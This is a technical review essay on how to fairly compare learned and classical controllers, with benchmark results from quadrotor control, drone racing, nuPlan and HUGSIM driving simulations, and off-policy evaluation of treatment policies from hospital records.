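Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller earns more reward than the learned policy, but their results support this only for the quadrotor with an arm. On the plain quadrotor, the learned policy did better on all three measures, and it fell 0.80 points short of a perfect score, compared with 1.55 for the geometric controller. With the arm, the geometric controller's lead was 0.17, small enough that another training run might reverse it, and the paper reports no spread across seeds.

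The learned policy returns to the path faster but then stays slightly off it, while the classical controller takes longer to recover but ends up with almost no error. The length of the flight therefore determines which has the lower average error. Suppose a learned controller is half a meter off course for half a second and 5 cm off from then on, while a classical one is half a meter off for a full second and then exact. The learned controller's root-mean-square error is lower over ten seconds (12 cm versus 16 cm) but higher over two minutes (5.9 cm versus 4.6 cm).

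These experiments measure tracking error, which alone doesn't show whether a flight would cause harm. A steady error of 5 cm is harmless in an open field but causes a collision if the planned path runs 3 cm from a wall. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often the error exceeds the available clearance, which averages don't show. The spread between trials gives some indication. On the plain quadrotor, the classical controller's position error had a standard deviation of 0.20 m, larger than its mean, while the learned policy's was 0.05 m. Since these errors cannot be negative, a minority of the classical flights must have strayed far from the path. Those flights would matter most near people, but the paper's error curves show only the median and the middle half of the trials.

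The warning about unequal baselines also applies to failure rates. If an evaluator leaves out the classical controller's feedforward terms, the drone will lag on every bend and hit more obstacles beside it, and the evaluator will wrongly credit learning for the difference in failure rates.

### Catching balls and flying with a wrong model

Kunapuli and colleagues also had the quadrotor with an arm catch thrown balls in simulation. Each controller made 100 runs of five catches at each difficulty. One learned policy observed the tip of the arm, and another observed only the quadrotor's center of mass, as the geometric controller does.

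| Time to reach the ball | Learned, observes arm tip | Learned, observes center of mass | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

When the quadrotor had two seconds to move, the classical controller did as well as the learned policies, but with 1.09 seconds it missed 63% of the balls while the best policy missed none. Part of this gap is due to differences in what the controllers observed. The policy that observed only the center of mass still caught twice as many balls as the classical controller, so the rest of the gap is probably due to the classical controller's fixed two-loop design. All three controllers were tuned or trained on hovering rather than catching. This treats them equally, but it departs from the paper's own advice to tune every controller on the task being tested.

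A dropped ball is a failure in the ordinary sense, so this result is the closest the paper comes to reporting a failure rate. It would matter for safety in any task where responding late causes an accident, such as dodging an object.

Errors in the simulator's model of the drone hurt the learned policy much more than the classical controller. Kunapuli and colleagues trained the policy and tuned the classical controller in a simple simulator whose motors respond instantly, then tested both with motors that take time to change speed and have a maximum speed. The policy's reward fell to 2.94, with an average position error of 0.86 m, while the classical controller's reward was still 12.71. They suspect that the policy had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. When they trained it with the realistic motors, its reward was 13.05 and it again outperformed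 the classical controller. Testing the first policy only in the simulator used to train it would not have revealed the problem.

Smaller uncertainties favored the learned policy. When the drone's mass, inertia and thrust varied at random within a 20% range, and both controllers had been tuned with that variation, the learned policy led by 1.40 points (13.56 to 12.16), compared with 0.75 on the unvaried drone. A network can adjust to many different drones during training, while the geometric controller has only eight parameters to tune.

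### Comparisons that count broken limits

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of simulated tasks for running classical and learned controllers under the same safety limits. The simulated systems are a cart balancing a pole and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions. The classical controllers include PID and LQR. PID reacts to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, while LQR calculates its gains from a simplified linear model. Predictive control uses a model to plan a short way ahead within the limits, carries out the first action and then plans again.

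On the cart-pole, Yuan and colleagues measured the share of time each controller spent outside the limits. A predictive controller that learns corrections to its model needed far less data to reach a low share than PPO with a safety layer, a kind of safety filter. After training, the two were about equal. Plain PPO also improved but never matched the predictive controller. The comparison favours the predictive controller because it starts with equations of motion and PPO does not. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this largely explains how little data it needs. The comparisons Kunapuli and colleagues criticise are unequal in the opposite direction.

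Their violation results leave out PID and LQR. Neither controller has a built-in way to respect limits, so including them could have shown how many violations follow from good tracking alone. The result for the safety layer also depends on the limits chosen. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, gave the layer one limit on the cart's position and another on the pole's angle. The layer could handle only one limit at a time and did badly even without disturbances.

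Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, counted violations on a later version of the suite, which adds a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. By default, about two thirds of this quadrotor's episodes began outside the angle limit, and the path it had to follow broke the speed limit on 41% of its steps, so even a controller that tracked the path perfectly would have committed many violations. Before counting violations, Kushwaha and Biron restored safe starting positions and shrank the path until a drone could follow it within the limits.

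The next comparison covered four versions of SAC: one with no safety measures, one with a fixed penalty for violations, one with an adjustable Lagrangian penalty, and one with a safety filter. Each result is an average over five seeds, with 50 episodes per seed.

| Version of SAC | Cart-pole episodes that broke a filtered limit | 3D quadrotor episodes that broke a filtered limit | 3D quadrotor steps that broke any limit |
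|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 58.0% | 2.0% | 12.2% |
| Fixed penalty | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter | 0% | 0% | 12.6% |

The filtered version never broke the limits its filter covers, but on this quadrotor task the filter covers only the minimum altitude. Across all limits, the filtered version did no better than SAC without safety measures. Kushwaha and Biron also remark that PID and LQR performed well below the learned methods, except for LQR on balancing the cart-pole. That remark is about general performance, so it doesn't show which controllers break the fewest limits. It would also be weak evidence against classical control unless PID and LQR were tuned as much as SAC.

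Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of learning. They replaced the filter's learned model of the drone's motion with the simulator's own equations and changed nothing else. The equations were 10 to 1,000 times more accurate over one step, but the violation rates were nearly the same. With either model, a drone 5% heavier than expected broke the altitude limit in every 3D episode because it had too little thrust to spare. The only clear difference was for a drone 5% lighter than expected, which broke a filtered limit in 26% of stabilization episodes with the learned model and 4% with the equations. A much more accurate model can therefore have almost no effect on failures that have another cause, such as weak motors.

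### Whether a shared objective is fair

Drone racing provides the main argument against making both controllers pursue the same objective. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a learned policy with two predictive controllers. One followed a precomputed fastest trajectory, which specifies where the drone should be at every moment. The other, a contouring controller, followed a path but chose its own speed. The learned policy had no path at all. At each step it earned reward for getting closer to the next gate:

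$$r_k=\lVert g_k-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g_k-p_k\rVert-b\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert ,$$

where $g_k$ is the center of the gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and the last term discourages fast rotation.

In a realistic simulation, the learned policy completed every run, the contouring controller completed 20%, and the trajectory follower completed none. Song and colleagues ran two experiments to find out why. In the first, a policy trained to follow the trajectory did so less accurately than the predictive controller given the same task. In the second, they trained one policy to follow the trajectory and another to make progress through the gates, and only the latter got through the realistic simulation. They conclude that learning does better because it can pursue a better objective. If so, a test that requires both methods to follow a given path removes the main advantage of learning.

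These results seem to contradict the motor experiment, in which the learned policy failed under realistic conditions and the classical controller did not. A likely explanation is that the controller that failed in each case depended on the drone behaving exactly as a simple model predicted. Kunapuli and colleagues' policy relied on the motors responding instantly, and the fastest trajectory in the race used all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections. Neither experiment shows that learned or classical controllers are more robust in general.

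Classical controllers have since improved. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) confined a contouring controller to a virtual tunnel through the gates and used an automatic search to find the settings that gave the best lap times. The table gives results from real flights.

| Controller | Average lap | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest trajectory, full thrust | none | 0% |
| Fastest trajectory, reduced thrust | 6.12 s | 100% |
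| Contouring, as tested by Song and colleagues | 5.54 s | 50% |
| Contouring, automatically tuned | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| Contouring, automatically tuned, with tunnel | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Learned policy | 5.35 s | 85% |

The reduced-thrust result, from earlier work that Song and colleagues cite, shows that a classical controller could already fly without crashing if it flew more slowly. An evaluator concerned only with crashes would have preferred that controller to the learned policy, even though its lap time was about 14% longer.

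With the tunnel, the classical controller nearly matched the learned policy's speed and had no crashes. But Krinner and colleagues flew only ten real episodes of three laps each, and a controller with an 85% success rate would complete all ten about one time in five. Their figures for the learned policy are identical to those of Song and colleagues, so they probably come from the earlier flights. The tunnel controller's model included corrections fitted to real flight data from the same track, while the policy had trained only in simulation. A version of the controller without the corrections also flew without a crash and averaged 5.41 s, so the corrections were not a decisive advantage.

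A better objective does not always require learning, either. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) gave a similar gate-progress objective to a classical controller that simulates thousands of possible action sequences and takes an average weighted toward the best ones. The controller took 6.56 s in a real flight, compared with a computed optimum of 6.33 s. The test did not include a learned policy or report crash rates, so it shows that a classical controller can use this objective, but not that it would match a policy trained on it.

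Each position is right for a different kind of test. When the task is to follow a path, as in Kunapuli and colleagues' experiments, it is fair to score both controllers on tracking. In a race, the path matters only as a way to get a fast lap, so requiring both controllers to follow it would handicap the learned policy. Krinner and colleagues avoid this by letting each controller work in its own way and tuning the classical one for the final result.

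A comparison of failure rates has to include crashes in its final result. Song and colleagues' policy lost 10 points of reward for every collision in training, while the objectives of the two predictive controllers had no collision term. Part of the policy's better crash record may therefore come from this difference rather than from learning. Adding the tunnel to the contouring controller, with the same automatic tuning and no corrections to the model, raised its success rate from 59.3% to 100%, which supports this explanation.

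## Driving simulations with hand-written and learned planners

Learned and classical controllers flew quadrotors about equally well when treated equally, but classical methods did better in simulated driving. A self-driving car's planner chooses its path and speed for the next few seconds, while other software detects road users and controls the steering. In 2023, a hand-written planner beat the purely learned ones on a leading benchmark. Researchers still dispute what that result means, because the simulated traffic, the scoring formula and the choice of test scenarios can each help or hurt a baseline.

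### A planner built on car-following

The nuPlan benchmark combines recorded drives with a simulator. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Each simulation starts from a moment in a recording. In open loop, the car follows the recorded human path whatever the planner proposes, and the score measures how close the proposals come to that path. In closed loop, the car follows the path the planner proposes.

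The other vehicles in closed loop either replay their recorded movements or react to the car. Reactive vehicles stay in the center of their lanes and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead:

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\Big(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\Big).$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ the desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap. The constant $a$ is the maximum acceleration, and $\delta$ is often 4. The formula has no term for the next lane. With $\delta = 4$, a vehicle at half its desired speed accelerates at $0.69a$ if the gap is twice the desired gap, and brakes at about $3a$ if the gap is half the desired gap.

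The same formula can drive the test car, and PDM-Closed, the planner that caused the upset, builds on it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planner predicts that all other road users will keep their current velocity for four seconds. It then generates 15 IDM proposals with different target speeds, simulates each one and scores it for traffic rules, progress and comfort. The car follows the highest-scoring proposal. PDM-Closed has no learned parts and cannot change lanes.

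The benchmark's own closed-loop score for a scenario is

$$\text{score}=\Big(\prod_i m_i\Big)\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{progress}+4\,\text{speed limit}+2\,\text{comfort}}{16},$$

where TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to a possible collision. The multipliers $m_i$ are 1 in a clean run. An at-fault collision or driving against the traffic lowers its multiplier to 0.5 or 0, and leaving the road or getting stuck makes the whole score zero.

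### The 2023 result and open-loop accuracy

Karnchanachari and colleagues' own baselines already showed the pattern. The last two planners in the table are neural networks that imitate human drivers.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster (learned) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
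| UrbanDriver (learned) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver's open-loop score is three times IDM's, but IDM drives better in closed loop. The recording keeps the car on the human's path in open loop, so errors don't build up, whereas a small error in closed loop can take the car into a situation absent from the network's training data. The straight-line planner is close to a null controller because it ignores other road users, and the raster planner scores only 0.09 higher when IDM controls the traffic.

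The team that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge entered PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the later part of its plan. The correction did little for closed-loop driving. In later tests, the planner scored 91.3 out of 100 with it and 91.6 without it. On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed scores 92.8 in replayed traffic and 92.1 in IDM traffic. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 89.6 and 82.7 for Diffusion Planner, the best earlier planner without hand-written parts.

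Many researchers had justified learned planning by arguing that hand-written rules don't generalize, and had compared learned planners mostly with one another. The result undermined that argument for routine driving, but it didn't show that rules can handle everything. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that lane following with collision checks is enough to solve most of Val14.

Good open-loop accuracy can be weak evidence that a planner drives well, because very simple networks can achieve it. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) gives results on nuScenes, another set of recorded drives. They include UniAD, an end-to-end model that turns camera images into a planned path through a chain of networks for detection, mapping, forecasting and planning. Its planned positions over three seconds differ from the human driver's by 0.65 m on average. Ego-MLP,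 a small network that receives data on the car's own motion but not on other road users, has a published error of 0.35 m.

Ego-MLP also has a lower collision rate than UniAD's planner, 0.37% against 0.53%, although it receives no information about its surroundings. Most cars keep roughly the same motion over a few seconds, so extrapolating that motion gives a good forecast. Open-loop testing also never exposes the network to the consequences of its own plans. A test on which a planner blind to traffic does this well is a poor measure of how well planners avoid traffic. The developers of PDM-Closed made a similar point on nuPlan with a network that was given only the car's motion and the centerline of its lane.

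Constant velocity is an even simpler baseline, and NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, includes it alongside a network of this kind. It is not always a strong baseline. If a car brakes at 1 m/s², the constant-velocity forecast is off by half a meter after one second and by 4.5 m after three. The straight-line planner scored only 0.22 in nuPlan's open-loop evaluation, so a planner that beats constant velocity there may still have learned nothing about other cars.

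### Two collision tests that disagree

Open-loop collision rates also depend on how the evaluator checks for a collision. *Look* compared UniAD's planner with a textbook lattice planner, which samples many smooth curves and picks the best-scoring one that hits nothing. Both planners used the output of UniAD's perception networks. The lattice planner's collision rate was about a quarter of UniAD's under one collision check and 2.7 times UniAD's under the other.

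| Collision test | Lattice planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Car's true outline, checked at every step | 0.14% | 0.53% |
| Coarse box that does not turn with the car | 0.75% | 0.28% |

Both rows use the same plans. Most of the lattice planner's collisions on the coarse test came from two scenes where the car was stationary and the test put its box in the wrong place, so the test with the true outline is more believable. But the coarse test is UniAD's own, and a researcher who followed it without looking at individual scenes would have concluded that the lattice planner was more dangerous.

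### Traffic that shares the planner's rules

Karnchanachari and colleagues raised the main objection to their own closed-loop result, which is that the reactive traffic uses nearly the same driver model as the IDM planner and may give that planner "an unfair advantage". The same objection applies to PDM-Closed. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) add in *When Planners Meet Reality* that IDM cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, and that such passive traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias the rankings.

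In Jaeger and colleagues' scores, PDM-Closed led Diffusion Planner by 3.2 points in replayed traffic, where the other cars do not use IDM, and by 9.4 points in IDM traffic. The driver model that PDM-Closed shares with the IDM traffic might therefore account for up to roughly two thirds of the larger lead, but it cannot explain the smaller one.

Scores in IDM traffic also understate how well humans drive. The recorded human path scores 93.5 in replayed traffic but 80.3 in IDM traffic, because a recording cannot respond when the simulated cars depart from what the real ones did. A planner that scores 90 in IDM traffic has outscored the recording, but it has not been compared with a human driver who could brake.

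Researchers have since tried other ways of controlling the surrounding traffic in the simulator. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses recordings, IDM, and SMART (a network trained on human driving) to control the other cars. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, November 2025) replaces the IDM cars with its own learned traffic model and scores the same planners in both kinds of traffic, using a random set of scenarios, Test14-random, and a difficult one, Test14-hard.

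| Planner | Random set, IDM | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, IDM | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Raster (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from the simple traffic and that learned planners improve without it. This is mostly right, but the raster planner, which is learned, also did worse. PDM-Closed still leads on the random set but falls behind both Diffusion Planner and PlanTF on the hard set.

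PDM-Closed scored lower than PlanTF and Diffusion Planner in the hard scenarios, but it failed outright slightly less often than PlanTF. Peng and colleagues report that PDM-Closed scored above zero in 80.9% of these scenarios, compared with 79.4% for PlanTF and 84.2% for Diffusion Planner. A score above zero means that the planner had no severe collision, stayed on the road and did not get stuck. PlanTF's advantage over PDM-Closed was in the quality of its driving, which reached an acceptable level on every main measure in 67% of scenarios, against 47% for PDM-Closed.

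The learned traffic may have its own bias. Like the imitation planners, the traffic model learns from recordings of human drivers, and it uses the same type of network as Diffusion Planner. To save computing time, Peng and colleagues let the model drive only the cars most likely to interact with the test car, while the rest follow their recordings. The results are similar to those from replayed traffic. On the hard set, PDM-Closed scores 65.1 in replayed traffic and 67.3 in learned traffic, while Diffusion Planner scores 76.0 and 75.7. This may be because the learned cars behave much as the real ones did, or because much of the traffic is still replayed.

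Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners in eight kinds of traffic. One planner, PPO, learned by self-play, in which a single policy controls every car in the scene. Its reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A scenario scored zero unless the car did all three. The table shows results for four of the eight kinds of traffic, on 1,000 random scenarios and 1,000 chosen for heavy interaction.

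| Traffic | PDM-Closed, random | PPO, random | PDM-Closed, interactive | PPO, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 | 24.1 | 45.1 |
| Recordings | 56.9 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 37.1 |
| Aggressive learned drivers | 55.4 | 58.0 | 20.8 | 46.5 |
| Cautious learned drivers | 47.7 | 52.3 | 8.4 | 40.1 |

On the random scenarios, PDM-Closed wins in four kinds of traffic and PPO wins in the other four, so an evaluator can determine which planner wins by choosing the traffic. PPO always wins on the interactive scenarios, partly because PDM-Closed waits behind obstacles instead of changing lanes to pass them.

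PPO's collision rate also depended heavily on how the other cars were controlled. On the interactive scenarios, it almost never caused a collision when the other cars ran the same kind of policy. In IDM traffic, which is supposed to be easier, its collision rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve, even after 100 billion training steps. A failure rate measured only in the traffic a policy was trained in can therefore greatly understate its failure rate in other traffic.

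### CaRL and the benchmark's own formula

PDM-Closed also chooses its plans with nearly the same formula that nuPlan uses to score them. It can therefore make the benchmark's trade-offs between progress, speed and comfort, while an imitation planner makes those of the human drivers it learned from. Look's lattice planner, which uses its own costs, gives a rough idea of how much this helps, though it differs from PDM-Closed in other ways too. It scores 90.0 and 90.4 on Val14, 2.8 and 1.7 points below PDM-Closed, so a hand-written planner evidently doesn't need the benchmark's formula to do well there.

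Jaeger and colleagues gave a learned planner the same advantage. They trained CaRL by reinforcement learning, at first with a simple reward that they had designed for the CARLA simulator:

$$r_t=\text{RC}_t\prod_i p_i-T.$$

$\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in the current step. The factors $p_i$ reduce it for faults such as speeding, and a collision ends the episode with a final penalty $T$. On nuPlan, the reward also includes a bonus for every step without a serious infraction, because a car that finished its route early otherwise had no incentive to keep avoiding collisions. The bonus makes up 60 of the 100 points available in an episode, more than route completion does. After 500 million training samples, the policy trained with this reward scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic, below PDM-Closed in both.

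A second version, which Jaeger and colleagues call "nuPlan tuned", scored 93.87 and 93.12. They changed the reward to weight progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the benchmark's ratio of 5:5:4:2, and doubled the training to one billion samples. They did not test the two changes separately. Both pairs of scores are correct, but the lower pair is in the main results and the higher in an appendix. Look quotes the lower pair. Distelzweig and colleagues write that PDM-Closed's 15 proposals clearly surpass CaRL, which is true only of the first version.

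| On Val14 | PDM-Closed | CaRL, simple reward | CaRL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, replayed traffic | 92.84 | 91.25 | 93.87 |
| Score, IDM traffic | 92.13 | 90.60 | 93.12 |
| Collision sub-score, replayed | 98.12 | 97.36 | 97.23 |
| Collision sub-score, IDM | 97.90 | 97.05 | 97.09 |
| Progress sub-score, replayed | 92.14 | 94.44 | 96.14 |
| Progress sub-score, IDM | 90.26 | 91.30 | 93.56 |

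CaRL was the first purely learned planner to outscore PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. GIGAFLOW, a concurrent system, scored 93.8 in IDM traffic but has no published score for the other kind. CaRL outscored PDM-Closed by driving farther, but its collision sub-score is 0.8 to 0.9 points lower, which corresponds to nine or ten more at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios if each counts in full. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but these results give an evaluator who cares mainly about collisions no reason to prefer CaRL.

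The comparison favors CaRL because it trained in the same two kinds of traffic used in the test and because it sets acceleration and steering itself. Most planners on nuPlan instead pass a path to a standard controller, which follows it imperfectly. With a more accurate controller, the recorded human's score in replayed traffic rises from 93.5 to 96.2. Tuned CaRL, at 93.87, therefore outscores the human only when the standard controller is used to reproduce the human's driving.

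Jaeger and colleagues don't recommend the tuned reward for general use. It worked badly in early experiments in CARLA because a stationary car gets full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision. nuPlan mostly avoids this problem by starting the car at the human's speed. With the simple reward, CaRL scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, while a hand-written planner called PDM-Lite scored 73. But PDM-Lite reads from the simulator which type of dangerous situation is coming and applies a rule written for it. No real car could do that, so PDM-Lite is a useful upper reference but not a fair comparison.

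### Test scenarios chosen by a baseline's failures

PDM-Closed lost its lead in learned traffic on Test14-hard, which consists of scenarios selected because they are hard for PDM-Closed. Any planner's rank would fall on a test selected for scenarios it finds hard. Suppose two planners each fail in 10% of scenarios and their failures are unrelated. In a test made up only of the first planner's failures, the first planner fails every time and the second fails 10% of the time.

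The published scores, which Look collected and added to, suggest how large the effect is. These are for replayed traffic.

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 65.1 | 27.7 |
| PLUTO (learned, with rules) | 92.9 | 80.1 | 12.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 76.0 | 13.9 |
| Look's lattice planner | 90.0 | 75.3 | 14.7 |
| Look's hybrid A* with optimization | 81.6 | 65.6 | 16.0 |

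Every planner drops by more than 12 points, so the scenarios are difficult. PDM-Closed drops about twice as much as the others. With an average drop, it would have scored about 78 and come second in this table instead of last. In IDM traffic the gap is smaller, with PDM-Closed dropping 17 points and the others 11 to 14.

Look's lattice planner beats PDM-Closed on Test14-hard by 79.3 to 75.2 in IDM traffic, though it loses to it on Val14. Look notes that Test14-hard was built from scenarios where PDM-Closed scored poorly, so the result is weak evidence that the lattice planner is better in difficult traffic generally. Such a set is still useful to PDM-Closed's developers, who need to know where it fails.

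It is fairer to select scenarios by the failures of a planner that is not in the comparison, or by features of the recordings. Distelzweig and colleagues selected their interactive set by counting features of the recordings, including crossing paths, nearby road users and moments less than three seconds from a collision. They also halved the rating of any scenario that required neither a turn nor a lane change. That is a sensible definition of difficulty, but it favors scenarios that PDM-Closed's design prevents it from completing.

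### Sixteen textbook planners behind UniAD's perception

On nuPlan, planners receive the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map. Hand-written rules might depend on that information more than learned planners do. In November 2026, Look tested this by replacing UniAD's learned planner with textbook planners. These received the detections and forecasts from UniAD's networks but no detailed map, and they sent plans in the same format to the same controller.

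Each of the sixteen planners combines one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to drive along it. The simplest path is a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles. A* searches a grid for the best route around them, hybrid A* considers only routes that a car can follow, and RRT* grows a tree of random samples toward the goal. Among the driving methods, the lattice method samples smooth curves, and optimization adjusts the steering and acceleration over three seconds from several initial guesses. The s–t search keeps to the path and chooses only the speed. The dynamic window method tries the arcs that the car could reach within half a second.

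The test took place in HUGSIM, which renders realistic camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. Its 436 scenarios range from roads with no inserted car to ones where an inserted car steers straight at the tested car. The tested car starts at 1 m/s, and a run ends when it hits something, finishes or leaves its route, or has driven for about 100 seconds. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average per-step mark for safety and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0.

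| Path | Lattice | Optimization | s–t search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. Six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. The sixteen average 33.5, 1.5 points above UniAD's planner, so a researcher who had picked one at random would probably have found little difference. Luck is unlikely to explain the best planner's lead of 9.7 points over UniAD's, even though the best of sixteen tends to look better than it is, because the lead is about seven standard errors and another planner gained 9.0. Look had tuned the textbook planners on nuScenes and changed nothing for HUGSIM.

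The gain of the best planner, hybrid A* with optimization, depended on what the inserted car did.

| Inserted car | Gain, with standard error | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | 10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | 9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
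| None | 8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner treats a standing car as an obstacle and plans a path around it, and it checks moving cars against their forecast positions at each time step. When a car steers at the vehicle, those forecasts are wrong because UniAD's networks do not predict the turn. The outcome then depends on timing. In the scenarios where the textbook planner did worst compared with UniAD's, UniAD's planner drove faster and had passed before the other car arrived.

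The measured gain with stationary cars may be somewhat too large, because HUGSIM ignores the direction of traffic and a car can pass an obstacle in the oncoming lane without penalty. nuPlan penalizes this. On its Val14 benchmark, the same planner scored 81.6, while the same optimization method scored 86.6 when it followed the center of the route. The standard errors in Look are also probably too small, because they are calculated as if HUGSIM's scenarios were independent, although many are variants of the same scenes.

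Replacing only the planner also helps find the cause of a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner rather than its perception. This is reasonable, although the two cars' cameras record different images once their paths separate. In 131 runs both planners hit a car, so either the planner or the perception could be at fault. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner avoided hitting a car but did not finish the route. Running the planners on the simulator's true positions would help separate planning failures from perception failures in the 131 runs, but Look has not done this.

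WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, outscored the textbook planner on the same HUGSIM scenarios, with a total of 44.9. Its lead comes from the easier scenarios, and the textbook planner is ahead on the second-hardest of the four levels, 34.8 to 30.6. WA-JEPA also has its own perception, so the difference between the totals does not show which of the two plans better. It is also not known whether a textbook planner would improve an end-to-end model with a stronger planner than UniAD's.

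### Fewer collisions per step, less of the route

All sixteen textbook planners collided less per driven step than UniAD's planner. Only the two best also completed more of the route, while the other fourteen drove more slowly and did not get as far. All sixteen would therefore have looked safer in a table of collisions per step, including the seven with lower overall scores.

The choice of exposure affects the comparison here, as it did with the two warehouse controllers. In one of Look's scenarios, a car stands 20 m ahead and UniAD's planner hits it after four seconds. A planner that crept straight forward at 1 m/s would hit the same car after 20 seconds, with a fifth of the collision rate per second. The s–t search behaved a little like this, barely accelerating from its starting speed, and it had the lowest average score of the four driving methods.

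The best planner also drove more slowly than UniAD's, at 2.2 m/s after the first second compared with 3.5 m/s. To test whether caution explained its success, Look grouped the scenarios by the difference in speed over the first four seconds. The textbook planner gained 4.0 points in the 133 scenarios where it was slower by more than 1.5 m/s, and 14.6 points in the 110 where the speeds differed by less than 0.5 m/s. If slow driving were the main reason for the gain, the gain should have been larger in the scenarios where the textbook planner was much slower.

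## Treatment policies judged from hospital records

Researchers can let a planner crash a simulated car, but they cannot let an untested program choose drug doses in intensive care and count how many patients die. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024), in *EpiCare*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. A hospital will not use a policy until someone has shown that it is safe, and the direct way to show that is to use it. Most researchers therefore train a policy on hospital records of past treatment, then use similar records to estimate how patients would have fared if the policy had chosen the doses. This estimation is called off-policy evaluation, and the usual baseline is the doctors' recorded practice.

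The records show how many of the doctors' patients lived, but the policy's result is an estimate of what would have happened under treatments that mostly never took place.

### Weighting the patients who match

A widely used method, weighted importance sampling, averages the outcomes of past patients but gives them unequal weights. A patient counts for more if the new policy would probably have chosen the recorded doses and the doctors would usually have chosen something else. With $G_i$ for patient $i$'s total reward, the estimated value of the policy is

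$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i\,G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_D(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_D$ the doctors' practice. Each fraction compares how likely $\pi$ and $\pi_D$ are to choose the recorded dose $a$ for a patient in state $s$. Nobody knows $\pi_D$ exactly, so researchers fit a model of it to the records.

An invented example has four patients, each with two decisions about one drug. The reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. The policy under test never gives the drug.

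| Patient | Recorded treatment | Doctors' chance of giving no drug | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mildly ill | none, none | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.2 | survived |
| B, mildly ill | none, none | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | survived |
| C, severely ill | none, none | 0.1, 0.2 | 50 | survived |
| D, severely ill | none, drug | 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | died |

The doctors average 50, because three of the four patients lived. The policy's estimate is 100, because the one patient who died received the drug and so has no weight. C supplies 95% of the total weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient's outcome. If C had died too, the estimate would be −89. If C were missing from the records, it would still be 100, but based only on the two mildest cases.

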